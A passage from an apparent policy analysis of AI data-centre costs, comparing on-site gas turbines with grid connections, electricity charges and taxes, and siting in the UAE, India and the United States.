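A company can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating its own electricity, usually with gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes 18 months from approval to first operation with on-site power and 30 months with a grid connection. On their figures, starting a year earlier is worth $5.4 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Doubling the price of turbines would add about $1.7 billion to the cost of the same campus, which implies that the turbines cost roughly that much. Buying them is therefore worthwhile if they save a year.

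On-site power is much less useful for avoiding charges. Virginia taxes electricity that a data centre generates for itself, and sales and property taxes on servers don't depend on where the power comes from. A campus that never joined the grid could avoid minimum demand charges and the cost of network upgrades. In AEP Ohio's territory, a campus of this size would save about $92 million a year in transmission capacity charges. But many companies use turbines only until their grid connection is ready, and then they owe the grid charges. Residents who object to noise and pollution are also unlikely to prefer a data centre with its own gas plant.

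### Building abroad

Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the lowest rates, including abroad. Avoiding most of the charges considered here would save too little to justify a move on its own. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that a 100-megawatt data centre has about the same total cost in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, though it does not count differences in how long very large sites wait for power.

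Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who account for time, rank the United Arab Emirates first of ten countries and the United States second. They estimate that a data centre in the Emirates is worth about 3.5 percent more than an American one. Losing typical state tax incentives would widen that gap to about 7 percent. A year's delay would hurt the United States more, dropping it to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

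That ranking leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, in which an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre in the Gulf. The Emirates would fall 1.7 percent behind the United States with six months of delay and higher insurance and shipping costs, and almost 8 percent behind in a long war. India is a more serious competitor on tax. It offers a 20-year tax holiday to foreign operators that serve customers around the world, which could save a 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million. That is about one and a half times the value of typical American state incentives, but India's slower construction still leaves it behind the United States in the main ranking.
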